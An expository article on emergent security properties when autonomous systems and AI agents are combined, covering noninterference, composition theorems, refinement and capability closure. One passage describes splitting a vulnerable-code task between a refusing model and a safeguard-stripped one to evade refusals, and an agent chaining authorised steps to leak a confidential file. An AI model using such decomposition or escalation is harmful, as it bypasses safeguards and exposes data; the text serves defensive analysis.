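# Security of Autonomous Systems in Combination: Specifying, Verifying and Enforcing Emergent Security Properties

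## Autonomous systems, their environment and emergent security properties

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human intervention. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that make bookings, buy things, write code or search databases on someone's behalf. Autonomy comes in degrees. In *TAS-S video*, an introductory talk from Lancaster University, Neeraj Suri applies the term to any technology that conducts a mission with "varied levels of absence of human intervention".

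Autonomous systems increasingly work together. Drones share airspace with other operators' drones, cars exchange positions with neighbouring cars, and one company's purchasing agent may negotiate with another company's sales agent. Checking each machine separately does not establish that the group is secure, because connecting machines opens new paths for data and influence. Connecting them can also produce protections that no single machine could have. An emergent security property is a security property, good or bad, that the whole system has but its individual parts do not.

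### Systems, environments and adversaries

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including people and the physical world, which make up its environment. Each component of a system is itself a system with its own environment, so the boundary depends on who draws it. For example, the maker of one drone treats every other drone in the sky as part of the environment, while someone planning traffic for a whole fleet treats the fleet as the system.

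Engineers who build adaptive machines usually describe the environment as what they cannot control, as *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) does. A drone's maker, for example, can make assumptions about other people's drones but cannot control them.

The environment also contains what Avižienis and colleagues call intruders, malicious people or systems that try to exceed their authority to alter or halt a service or to read confidential information. Security researchers more often call them adversaries, and they include corrupt insiders, who may have valid accounts. Suri uses intent to separate security from the related field of dependability. A deliberate disturbance is a security problem, while one that comes from a bug, a gap in the specification or excessive stress is a dependability problem. The distinction matters for testing because engineers can estimate how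 often accidents happen, but an adversary can wait for the worst moment.

Security combines three attributes. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. Integrity is the absence of unauthorised alterations to the system. Availability is readiness to deliver correct service for authorised actions only.

### An illustration: the shared landing site

In a hypothetical example, two competing firms, A and B, deliver parcels by drone to the same part of a city and share one rooftop landing pad. A third company runs the site using a program, the controller, which receives landing requests by radio, grants clearances and announces when the pad is free.

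Each firm must keep its customers' addresses secret from the rival firm and the site operator. Only one drone may use the pad at a time. The drones learn new routes from records of wind, flight times and waits at the pad. No one controls the whole arrangement. Each firm controls its own drones and the operator controls the pad, but none of them controls the weather or the neighbours' radio equipment. Possible adversaries include an employee of firm B with ordinary access to the landing schedule, and an outsider who uses a transmitter to forge clearances.

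### The adaptation loop

Route learning makes these drones adaptive systems, which change their behaviour, configuration or learned model while in use. Engineers commonly describe adaptation as a MAPE-K loop, in which four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the loop belongs to a managing system that supervises a managed system. In a drone, the managing system decides whether to change how the managed system flies.

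Suppose firm A wants every parcel delivered within thirty minutes. The monitor records a strong headwind and a nine-minute wait at the pad, and updates the stored knowledge. The analyser compares current and expected conditions with the goal and finds that evening flights will miss it. The planner evaluates options, such as an eastern approach or an earlier departure, and works out the steps from the current configuration to the new one. The executor loads the new route. On the next flight, the monitor collects new data, which partly reflect the change.

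An adversary who cannot access the drone's software can still influence the drone through this loop by manipulating what the monitor measures. A few bogus landing requests would make the pad look congested and push firm A's drones onto another route. Honest neighbours can influence each other in the same way. When firm A changes its arrival times, firm B's drones meet different waits and adapt in turn. Li and colleagues survey proposals to use generative AI in every part of the loop, such as language models that interpret logs for the monitor or plan from written documentation. With these models in the loop, text from outside can also alter how the machine behaves.

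### Ways of joining systems

Composition joins systems through messages, physical effects or a shared environment. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, precisely defined the cases that involve messages. In a cascade, one system's output becomes another's input, as when a drone only reports its position to the controller. In feedback, the second system's output also returns to the first and affects what it does next, as when a drone requests the pad and then lands or waits according to the reply.

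McLean proved that cascades generally preserve the kind of confidentiality property he studied, but feedback generally does not, and he advised designers to avoid feedback whenever possible. Designers can hardly avoid it at a landing site, because a clearance is a reply to a request.

Systems can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes two home-automation apps that interact through room temperature. One turns on a heater, and the other opens a window when the room gets warm. An adversary who controls the heater can therefore open the window. Someone reading one app at a time would miss this connection, because neither app's code need mention the other. Such connections are common. *IoTGaze* (2020) examined 183 apps for SmartThings, a home-automation platform, and found nine physical channels between them. Light,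 energy use and temperature produced the most interactions.

Drones interact physically through the air they disturb, the radio spectrum and the pad. An analyst can model a shared environment in McLean's scheme by treating the room or the air as another system with inputs and outputs, but must first know which physical quantities to include.

The participants can change too. *SoK* (2026), a survey ("systematisation of knowledge") paper on groups of AI agents, treats membership as part of the system's security state. Whoever runs such a group has to update admission, trust and revocation as members join, leave or change roles. If a third delivery firm starts using the pad, the security analysis for two firms no longer describes the site.

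### Traces, properties, specifications and policies

A trace records one run of a system as a sequence of events or states. In one possible trace of the landing site, drone A requests the pad, the controller grants it, drone A lands, drone A leaves, and drone B receives a clearance. McLean represents a system by the set of all traces it can produce.

In the framework he starts from, a property is also a set of traces, namely those that meet some requirement. If *S* is the set of traces the system can produce and *P* is the set of traces that meet the requirement, the system has the property exactly when *S* ⊆ *P*, that is, when every possible run is acceptable. The rule about the pad is a property in this sense, because a single run is enough to tell whether two drones ever occupied the pad together. Secrecy of addresses is a hyperproperty, a requirement that can be checked only by comparing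 runs, in this case to see whether a different address would have looked any different to an outsider.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses "specification" to mean a description of what a system should do. McLean adopts a version that also covers the environment. It accepts every trace that shows the desired behaviour, and every trace in which the environment breaks the stated restrictions on inputs. Suppose the landing controller's specification assumes that drones always answer radio calls. If a drone stays silent, the controller meets its specification whatever it does next. This is convenient for proofs but much less so for defending the rooftop, because an adversary can send a silent drone.

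A security policy is a set of rules that state who or what may do which action, with which data, under which conditions. For example, a rule might say that a drone may descend only while it holds a current clearance. Sogokon and colleagues quote a similar rule from aviation's Rules of the Air, which forbids aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. The policy governs actions, but the property it is meant to secure concerns the outcome, so a system can follow the policy and still violate the property. If a faulty controller issues two clearances at once, both drones can land on the same pad while obeying the policy.

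### What counts as emergence

*Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (Xu, 2014) informally defines a security property of a system as emergent if the system's lower-level components do not possess it. Its clearest example uses a model of attacks that spread from machine to machine. In each time step, defenders clean a compromised machine with probability β, and an attack crosses a given link with probability γ. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which records which machines can reach which. λ₁ roughly measures how densely the network is connected. In this model, attacks eventually die out if λ₁ < β/γ and persist if λ₁ > β/γ.

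When each of *n* machines can attack every other, λ₁ equals *n* − 1. Two separate networks of eight such machines each have λ₁ = 7, so with β/γ = 10 both clear their infections. Connecting every machine to every other raises λ₁ to 15 and the attacks persist, although no machine has become weaker and the defenders clean as well as before. The result depends heavily on how the networks are joined, since a single link between them raises λ₁ only to about 7.14 and attacks still die out.

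Anyone who knows the four numbers in this example can predict the result, so John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, would hesitate to call it emergent. In his 2013 talk *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he uses the word "resultant" for systems whose large-scale qualities follow straightforwardly from their parts, and he suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance". He notes that traffic jams look emergent until modellers add the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. He thinks system failures that no one predicted are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, and he attributes them all to ignorance.

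That ignorance takes two forms that matter for security. Engineers may overlook a requirement. For example, they might prove that the pad never holds two drones but forget to require that each firm gets a fair share of landings, which has no meaning for a single drone. They may also overlook an interaction. Suppose they prove that firm A's drone and the controller together keep the pad rule, and that the two firms' drones together keep a safe distance in the air. A failing radio on firm B's drone could still drown out the message that cancels firm A's clearance, breaking the pad rule even though firm A's drone and the controller are working correctly. According to Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines because such interactions can be overlooked.

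Xu asks where a property resides, while Rushby asks whether anyone anticipated it. Xu's definition is more useful for security because it does not depend on what engineers expected. The answer to Rushby's question then determines the remedy. If engineers know the interactions, they can calculate or prove what the combination will do; otherwise, they have to search for interactions, or monitor the system while it runs and limit the damage. Even knowing the rules is not always enough to predict behaviour, because, as Rushby accepts, some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself.

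Another of Xu's examples shows that emergence can both harm and help security. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly compute a result from their private data and reveal nothing beyond what the result implies. Some protocols that are provably secure alone become insecure when run alongside others. Security can be recovered under an extra assumption, such as that a majority of the parties remain uncompromised. The restored security is also emergent, because only a group can have a majority.

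Experiments suggest that combining AI agents weakens security more often than it improves it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found groups more vulnerable than standalone agents in most configurations, and arrangements of specialist agents up to 3.8 times as vulnerable. No design was safer in every setting, and choices that lowered the risk in one could raise it in another. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect from the design alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and testing them together over many rounds.

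### The research problem

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security (TAS-S), a British project at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, worked on this problem for physical machines from November 2020 to October 2024. TAS-S's *Research Strand 1* identifies fundamental challenges in specifying interfaces for autonomous systems and the security properties that emerge when those systems combine with each other or with their environment. It notes that adaptivity adds to the difficulty, and proposes a framework of security policies that apply at run time.

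At the landing site, an interface specification would define what a drone discloses to the controller and what it may rely on in return. The emergent properties are the pad rule and the secrecy of addresses, which no single party can guarantee. Both must still hold whenever a route changes, and someone has to apply the rules while the drones are flying.

The project objects to the assumptions behind existing security methods. A security argument, in Suri's account, starts from a list of what can go wrong and a model of the system, and concludes that confidentiality, integrity or availability holds. Attackers can act outside both the list and the model, which are bound to be incomplete for machines in open surroundings. Suri grants that engineers can secure a particular car or drone for a particular mission, but calls the results "very specific and very expensive point solutions". Lancaster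 University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node*, the official project record, goes further and describes classical approaches as unrealistic or non-scalable for networked, changing systems. These were arguments for starting a research programme, and no measurements support them. By the end of the programme, TAS-S (2024) listed work on formal specification, automated proof and machine learning across distributed devices under this strand.

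A fixed property can be verified even for a non-deterministic system, because a set of traces can contain many outcomes for the same input, and a proof that *S* ⊆ *P* covers all of them. TAS-S therefore overstates the problem when it argues that such verification fails because autonomous systems are often non-deterministic and can act differently in the same situation. Adaptation is a more serious problem because it changes *S*. If the drones learn a new approach to the pad after the proof is completed, the proof does not cover that approach unless the engineers had already shown that every route the drones could learn stays within *P*.

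## How secure components can leak information once connected

Firm A could encrypt every customer's address and still reveal some of them, because a rival could infer an address from when a drone arrives or which direction it comes from. A definition of secrecy therefore has to cover indirect leaks as well as direct ones. The usual starting point is a definition from 1982. Later researchers weakened it to fit systems whose inputs do not fully determine their behaviour, then found that some of the weaker versions can fail when two systems are connected.

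### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines secrecy as noninterference, which means that nothing one group of users does changes what another group can see.

Their model is a machine with a set of states. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. Let purge(*G*, *w*) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command from members of group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if

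view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*))

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*. The formula compares a run with the run that would have followed if *G* had done nothing. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that some users can create, change and delete without interfering with user *u*. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine must always tell *u* that it does not exist, whatever the others have done with it.

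The definition can also apply to particular commands. Firm A might require only that entering an address makes no difference to what firm B sees. Even this is too strict for the landing site, because a drone without an address stays on the ground and never requests the pad. A workable requirement would compare flights that have different addresses and allow firm B to see when the pad is busy. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded secrets that someone infers from information they are allowed to have. If firm B is allowed to see landing times, the definition does not cover what it infers from them.

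### Systems with free choices

The formula assumes that a given sequence of commands always produces the same view. In many systems, the view also depends on scheduling, message delays or random numbers, so two runs can look different for reasons unrelated to any secret. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) therefore regard noninterference as meaningful only for deterministic systems.

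For other systems they start from deducibility security, which asks what an observer can rule out. Every possible sequence of visible events must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. Generalised noninterference is a similar requirement, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as a comparison of three runs. In simplified notation, it reads

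∀π ∀π′ ∃π″: secret-inputs(π″) = secret-inputs(π) and visible(π″) = visible(π′).

For any two runs π and π′ that the system can produce, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of π with the visible inputs and outputs of π′. An observer who sees only the visible inputs and outputs of π′ then cannot rule out the secret inputs of π.

Researchers call such definitions possibilistic because they consider which runs can happen but not how often. This makes them quite weak. For example, a system that publishes its secret in 99 runs out of 100 and a random value in the other satisfies deducibility security, because no published value rules out any secret. McLean also objected, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, that deducibility describes mutual sharing of information, whereas a leak has a direction. Possibilistic definitions stayed popular because they are much simpler to work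 with than probabilistic ones.

### McCullough's parity counters

McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) addressed what happens to these properties when systems are combined. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, describe a counterexample in which two systems each satisfy deducibility security but the combined system does not.

The first system, X, can receive and send any number of secret messages. At any time, it can publicly announce "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. Someone who hears "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the secret outputs are hidden too. If X received two messages, for example, it must have sent an odd number, but the observer cannot see those. The second system, Y, works the same way, except that it receives "stop" as an input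 from elsewhere.

Now suppose an engineer connects them. X's secret messages and its "stop" signal go to Y, and Y's secret messages go to X. Outsiders can still send secret messages to either system, but neither system sends secret messages outside the pair. Each message between X and Y raises both counts by one, since one system sends it and the other receives it. The table shows a short run with and without one secret message from outside.

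| Event | X's count | Y's count | X's count without the outside message | Y's count without the outside message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X sends a secret message to Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y sends a secret message to X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A secret message reaches X from outside | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| X sends a secret message to Y | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X stops and its signal stops Y | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Public announcement | even | odd | odd | odd |

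If *s* messages pass between the systems, *a* reach X from outside and *b* reach Y from outside, then X counts *s* + *a* messages and Y counts *s* + *b*. The counts add up to 2*s* + *a* + *b*, so the announcements differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. Anyone who hears "even" from one system and "odd" from the other knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

The mistake resembles using a one-time pad twice. A one-time pad is a random key that hides a message perfectly if it is used only once. Here *s* is the key. It hides *a* in X's announcement and *b* in Y's, and comparing the announcements cancels it. The analysis of X alone was correct, but it relied on nobody else publishing anything about X's secret messages.

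One bit per run is a small leak, but Brackin and colleagues warn that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

### A leak from components that leak nothing

McLean uses another of McCullough's examples to consider the objection that X and Y might have been leaking all along, in their probabilities, and that the connection only made the leak obvious. In this example, two systems process secret jobs. When a "cancel" command arrives, a system with no job in progress may publish "nothing to cancel", but does not have to. Once connected, the systems pass their finished jobs to each other, so a job that enters the pair never leaves.

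McLean assumes that an idle system publishes the message half the time, and that each system, used alone, finishes jobs faster than a malicious program with secret access can submit them. Each system is therefore always idle when "cancel" arrives and publishes half the time whatever the malicious program does, so neither leaks anything, even statistically.

Connecting the two systems creates a leak that did not exist before. If the malicious program submits nothing, both systems publish "nothing to cancel" in a quarter of runs. If it submits a job, one system is always holding that job, so they never both publish it. The program can therefore signal to an outsider by submitting or withholding a job. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although his probabilities give ½ log₂(5/4), or about 0.16.

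The example depends on messages travelling instantly. On a real radio link, "cancel" might arrive while the job was between systems, and both systems could then report nothing to cancel. An outsider could no longer be certain after one run whether a job was circulating, but would still see the double message less often than usual when one was.

### Restrictiveness

The parity example fails because Y, unlike X, does not control when "stop" occurs. X can always change its parity by sending one more secret message before it stops, but Y cannot do this if "stop" arrives immediately after a secret message. For Y, a secret message followed by "stop" therefore has a different effect from "stop" alone, and deducibility security does not prohibit this.

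McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which survives connection. Two states count as equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and two sequences of events count as equivalent if their visible events are the same. In the version that Brackin and colleagues give, a machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

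1. It accepts every input in every state.
2. If one state can move to a new state on some inputs, any equivalent state can move to an equivalent new state on equivalent inputs.
3. If one state can produce some outputs, any equivalent state can produce equivalent outputs and end in an equivalent state.

A secret input must therefore leave the visible part of the state unchanged. Y breaks this rule because every secret message changes its parity. Parity belongs to the visible part because it determines what Y outputs when told to stop.

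The proof that restrictiveness survives connection considers one event at a time. It starts with two equivalent states of a connected pair of restrictive machines. If one machine can produce an output in one of these states, then by condition 3 it can produce an equivalent output in the other. The second machine receives equivalent inputs, so by condition 2 it moves to equivalent states. The pair is again in equivalent states, and the same argument applies to the next event. The argument also covers feedback, because a returning message is another event.

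The result also applies to untrusted programs. A program with a single security level is restrictive, whatever its code does, if it receives only from that level or below and sends only to that level or above. Engineers can therefore confine the program instead of inspecting it, which is useful when other people own some of the machines.

Restrictiveness excludes Y, although Y is harmless alone. It also cannot be applied to a machine that sometimes refuses input, because the sender then learns something about the machine's state when an input is accepted. Brackin and colleagues stress that such machines are not necessarily insecure. To satisfy restrictiveness, a landing controller that ignores requests when its queue is full would instead have to accept every request as input and send explicit refusals that do not depend on anyone's secrets. Proving restrictiveness also requires knowing a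 machine's internal states, which firm A is unlikely to know for firm B's drones.

### Which properties survive which connections

McLean's 1994 theory explains these failures. For any two possible runs, each property he compares requires a possible run that combines the secret part of one with the visible part of the other. The properties differ in how much of this combined run they specify. The table shows whether each property still holds when two systems that have it are combined. In a product, the systems operate side by side without communicating.

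| Property | What must also be a possible run | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | All secret events of one run with all visible events of another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Any run with its secret events removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Secret inputs of one run with visible events of another; secret outputs may differ | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
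| Generalised noninference | Any run with its secret inputs removed; secret outputs may differ | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

In a cascade, the downstream system only has to accept what the upstream system sends. With feedback, the upstream system must also accept what comes back in each round, and there may be no combined run that both systems can accept. If the engineer removes the link from Y to X in the parity counter example, Y's secret messages leave the pair unobserved and can again change Y's parity without changing X's. The two announcements then reveal nothing about the outside messages.

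Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a method of composition that preserves noninterference with feedback.

The properties that still hold under ordinary feedback also have drawbacks. Separability forbids visible events from affecting secret ones. It would reject a controller that logs public landing requests and sends the log over a secret channel, even though this leaks no secret. It would also reject firm A's route learning, because public waiting times affect its confidential plans. McLean notes that the restriction is milder than it looks, because people with secret access can be allowed to read the public channels directly.

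Noninference is too weak for many purposes. Suppose a system displays "busy" whenever secret work is in progress, and either "busy" or "idle" when there is none. Removing the secret work from any run leaves a run the system could also produce, so the system satisfies noninference. But anyone who sees "idle" learns that no secret work is in progress. McLean also considers noninference too strong for systems that can produce secret outputs without secret inputs.

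Feedback can arise even when data flow only one way, because control signals may have to flow both ways. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby gives the example of a queue, whose sender needs confirmation that its message has arrived. A sender that overwrites a shared record with its latest state needs no reply. Rushby makes this distinction to stop errors from spreading backwards, but a confirmation is also feedback in McLean's sense.

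Engineers can also remove connections. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes partitioning, which lets programs share a processor or network as if each had its own, with only the connections that engineers configure. Partitioning can enforce a requirement that no information flows between two programs. Many secure systems need some flow, however, and pass it through a component that removes the sensitive parts. Partitioning ensures that nothing bypasses this component, but engineers still have to show that the component removes what it should. Partitioning also requires control over whatever the programs share, and no one controls the air around the landing site.

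### The refinement paradox

A specification usually leaves some choices open, and engineers settle them as they build the system. This process, called refinement, removes possible runs without adding any. A trace property such as the pad rule still holds after refinement, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every run in any subset. Secrecy may be lost, because it depends on alternative runs that could explain what an observer sees, and refinement may remove them.

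The computer scientist Jeremy Jacob drew attention to this problem in the late 1980s, and it became known as the refinement paradox. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) gives a simple example in which a secret can take two values. Ordinary refinement allows an engineer to fix the secret at one of them, so everyone can predict it and it is no longer secret. McLean gives the extreme example of a system that can produce every conceivable run. This system reveals nothing, because anything it displays is compatible with any secret, but one of its refinements copies each secret input to the public output.

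Morgan's solution is to track what an attacker still does not know. The "shadow" of a hidden variable is the set of values it could have, given everything the attacker has seen. For each outcome of the implementation, the specification must allow the same outcome with a shadow that is no larger, so an attacker never learns more from the implementation than the specification permits.

Morgan had to strengthen this definition several times because programs that looked equivalent alone behaved differently inside larger ones. For example, suppose two programs each choose a hidden value *h* of 0 or 1. The first publishes *v* = *h* and the second publishes *v* = 1 − *h*. Both reveal *h* completely, and both can publish 0 or 1. But if the next instruction adds *h* to *v*, the first program publishes 0 or 2 and the second always publishes 1. Morgan therefore considers *v*, *h* and the shadow together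 in his final definition.

His method assumes an attacker who remembers every visible value and can see which branch the program takes. A program that branches on a secret therefore counts as leaking it, even if neither branch does anything.

Another approach is to accept a specification only if all its refinements are secure. However, Murray and Lowe point out in *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* that some refinements of a combined system correspond to no possible implementation, since implementations often combine separate refinements of the components. A secure design can therefore fail the test because of behaviour it could never have.

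### Learned preferences

Morgan and McLean write about systems that engineers refine. Applying their results to systems that refine themselves through learning is an inference, but it follows quite directly from the definitions. A system that learns to prefer one option uses the others less often or not at all, and those other options may have been concealing a secret.

Suppose firm A's drones can approach the pad from the north, east or west, and at first choose at random. Customers are spread evenly over three districts, one in each direction. An employee of firm B who sees a drone arrive from the north learns nothing about where it has been. The drones then learn that the approach nearest the customer saves time, and always use it. The specification already allowed every route and the pad rule still holds, but the employee can now tell which district a drone has visited from the direction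 it arrives.

The earlier precaution of showing that every learnable route satisfies the specification therefore protects the pad rule but not the addresses. To protect the addresses, engineers would have to show that the choice of route stays independent of the address after learning. For example, it would be safe for the drones to learn to always come from the north, because their direction would then reveal nothing about the address.

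Partial preferences are harder to detect. If the drones use the nearest approach 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, every combination of district and approach remains possible, so a possibilistic test finds no leak. Yet the observer's chance of guessing the district correctly rises from one in three to nine in ten. Checking a learning system for leaks therefore requires knowing how likely each run is, as well as which runs are possible.

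### Universal composability

In cryptography, Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) includes a system's surroundings in the definition of security, rather than defining security for the system alone and then checking whether it still holds once the system is connected to others.

Canetti compares a real protocol with an ideal service run by an imaginary trusted party, which collects everyone's inputs and returns only the permitted results. A third program, called the environment, stands for everything else that might be running. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. A protocol π securely realises the ideal service *F* if, for every attacker *A* on the protocol, there is a simulated attacker *S* on the service such that no environment *Z* can tell which of the two it is dealing with:

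∀*A* ∃*S* ∀*Z*: real(π, *A*, *Z*) ≈ ideal(*F*, *S*, *Z*).

The symbol ≈ means that the environment has a negligible chance of telling the real protocol from the ideal service. Canetti proved that designers can replace the ideal service in a larger protocol with the real protocol without giving an attacker any new advantage. The definition already allows for feedback because the environment can choose each message in response to earlier ones.

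The parity counter X would fail this test. Its ideal version would announce "odd" or "even" at random, independently of the secret messages. An environment acting as Y could count the messages it exchanged with X and check whether the announcement matched the total's parity. The real X's announcement would always match, while the ideal version's would match only half the time.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker and the environment have limited computing power, and most protocols also depend on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The basic theorem assumes that separate runs of a protocol do not share secret state such as a signing key, although later versions relax this. Some tasks also need a trusted setup. In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties cannot achieve universally composable commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, by exchanging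 messages alone. The two parties can achieve it if both trust a random string that someone else has published. With more parties, an honest majority can replace this setup.

The model must also include every channel that an attacker can use. A universally composable protocol could protect the messages that request and grant clearances at the landing site. But it would not stop firm B's employee from watching which way the drones fly, unless the designers had modelled flight paths as visible to the environment.

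## How AI agents can do together what none can do alone

Connecting systems can create new abilities as well as leaks. Suppose a firm runs one AI agent that can read customer records and another that can post public delivery notices. Neither can publish a customer's address by itself. Once the first agent can pass text to the second, they can publish the address together, even though nobody has changed either agent's permissions.

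### Capabilities and joint rules

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a way to calculate what a group of agents could do. Its model consists of a list of capabilities, such as searching for flights or sending email, and a list of rules. Each rule names the capabilities it needs and those it produces, and it applies only when everything it needs is available. This structure is a directed hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several points rather than just one.

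The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A*. To compute it, start with *A*, apply every rule whose inputs are all present, add the outputs, and repeat until nothing new appears. In Spera's example, an agent that books a trip to Paris can at first only read the customer's request and look up their profile.

| Round | Capabilities used | Capabilities gained |
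|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Customer profile, flight search and hotel search | Price comparison |
| 3 | Price comparison and visa check | Flight booking |
| 3 | Price comparison | Hotel booking |
| 4 | Flight booking and hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Local activities |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance | Discount bundle |

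Without the customer profile, the process would stop after the first round, because price comparison needs the profile and every later step depends on price comparison.

A program can compute the closure quickly by counting each rule's missing inputs. Whenever a capability appears, the program subtracts one from the count of every rule that needs it, and a rule applies when its count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* inputs each, this takes on the order of *n* + *mk* steps.

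### Two safe agents that form an unsafe pair

The model's user also lists forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden ones. Spera's central result is that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined, and an example with three capabilities is enough to prove it.

Let *R* be reading customer records, *P* publishing notices and *L* publishing a customer's address. *L* is forbidden, and the only rule is that *R* and *P* together produce *L*. Then:

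- cl({*R*}) = {*R*}, because the rule also needs *P*.
- cl({*P*}) = {*P*}, because the rule also needs *R*.
- cl({*R*, *P*}) = {*R*, *P*, *L*}, which contains the forbidden capability.

The joint rule is essential because, if every rule needed only one input, each capability the pair reached could be traced back along a chain to a single starting capability. The agent that held that capability could have reached the end of the chain alone, so a check on that agent would have found the problem.

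Testing agents in pairs can miss security failures that arise only in larger groups. If a forbidden outcome requires three capabilities and three agents hold one each, every pair passes the test, but the full group fails.

The model pools the agents' capabilities, which assumes that whatever one agent has can reach the others. Keeping the agents apart is not enough if someone outside the group can use them all. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been removed. The experimenters divided the job of writing vulnerable code between the models, giving each the parts it could do and would not refuse. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, and the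 combination succeeded 43 per cent. The two models did not have to communicate, because the attacker passed the pieces between them.

A single agent can combine permissions in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of actions that are each authorised but together exceed what anyone meant to authorise. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and send the summary outside the company. In tests for *ChainCaps* (2026), attacks of this general kind succeeded between 25 and 68 per cent of the time against five leading models before the experimenters added a defence.

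### Testing a coalition

Spera calls a group of agents a coalition and proposes testing it against a list of minimal unsafe sets. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that leads to something forbidden but becomes safe if any one capability is removed. In the example, {*R*, *P*} is such a set. A coalition is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include at least one of these sets. Every unsafe set contains a minimal one, which can be found by discarding capabilities until removing any other would make the set safe. Conversely, adding capabilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe, because the closure can only grow.

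The cost of a check depends on the question.

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is this coalition safe? | One closure |
| Is this particular set a minimal unsafe set? | One closure, plus one for each capability in the set |
| What is the smallest unsafe set of permitted capabilities? | No fast general method is known |
| What are all the minimal unsafe sets? | The list can grow exponentially |

A defender who knew the smallest unsafe set would know how few permissions an attacker has to collect. Finding it is at least as hard as the hitting set problem, a standard NP-hard problem of finding the fewest items that include at least one from every group. The full list of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous even for a simple system. If a forbidden result takes 20 steps and either of two tools can perform each step, there are at least 2²⁰ such sets, more than a million.

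Spera instead claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard (coNP-complete). That cannot be right unless P = NP, because computing a handful of closures settles the question. The mistake matters in practice because the paper recommends preparing the full list of minimal unsafe sets in advance so that later checks are fast. An engineer who only wants to know whether a particular coalition is safe can compute its closure without the list. The list is useful for deciding which permissions to separate.

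The paper's three-capability example contradicts another of its theorems, which states that a new capability adds less to the closure the more capabilities the agents already have. In the example, *P* adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that contains *R*, because *P* and *R* together also give *L*. The paper's guarantee for a step-by-step method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, but its result about unsafe pairs does not.

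### How often tasks have joint dependencies

To find out whether joint rules are common, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that use several software tools. The records came from two benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. TaskBench includes diagrams of which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies by looking for steps that no single earlier capability could explain. Two people also labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but their agreement does not measure the program's accuracy.

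Joint dependencies appeared in 42.6 per cent of the records (47.4 per cent for ToolBench and 36.5 per cent for TaskBench). Spera then compared ways of planning these tasks. When tools finished at different times, the baseline, a conventional workflow planner, started a step before all its inputs were ready in 38.2 per cent of cases with joint dependencies. A planner that used only one-to-one dependencies did so in 21.4 per cent. The closure-based planner never made this error, because its design prevents it.

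It is unclear how many cases the 38.2 per cent covers. Spera gives 280 records, but the published margin of error fits all 383 records with joint dependencies. Two further benchmarks, which would test the dependency labels against independent labels, are pending.

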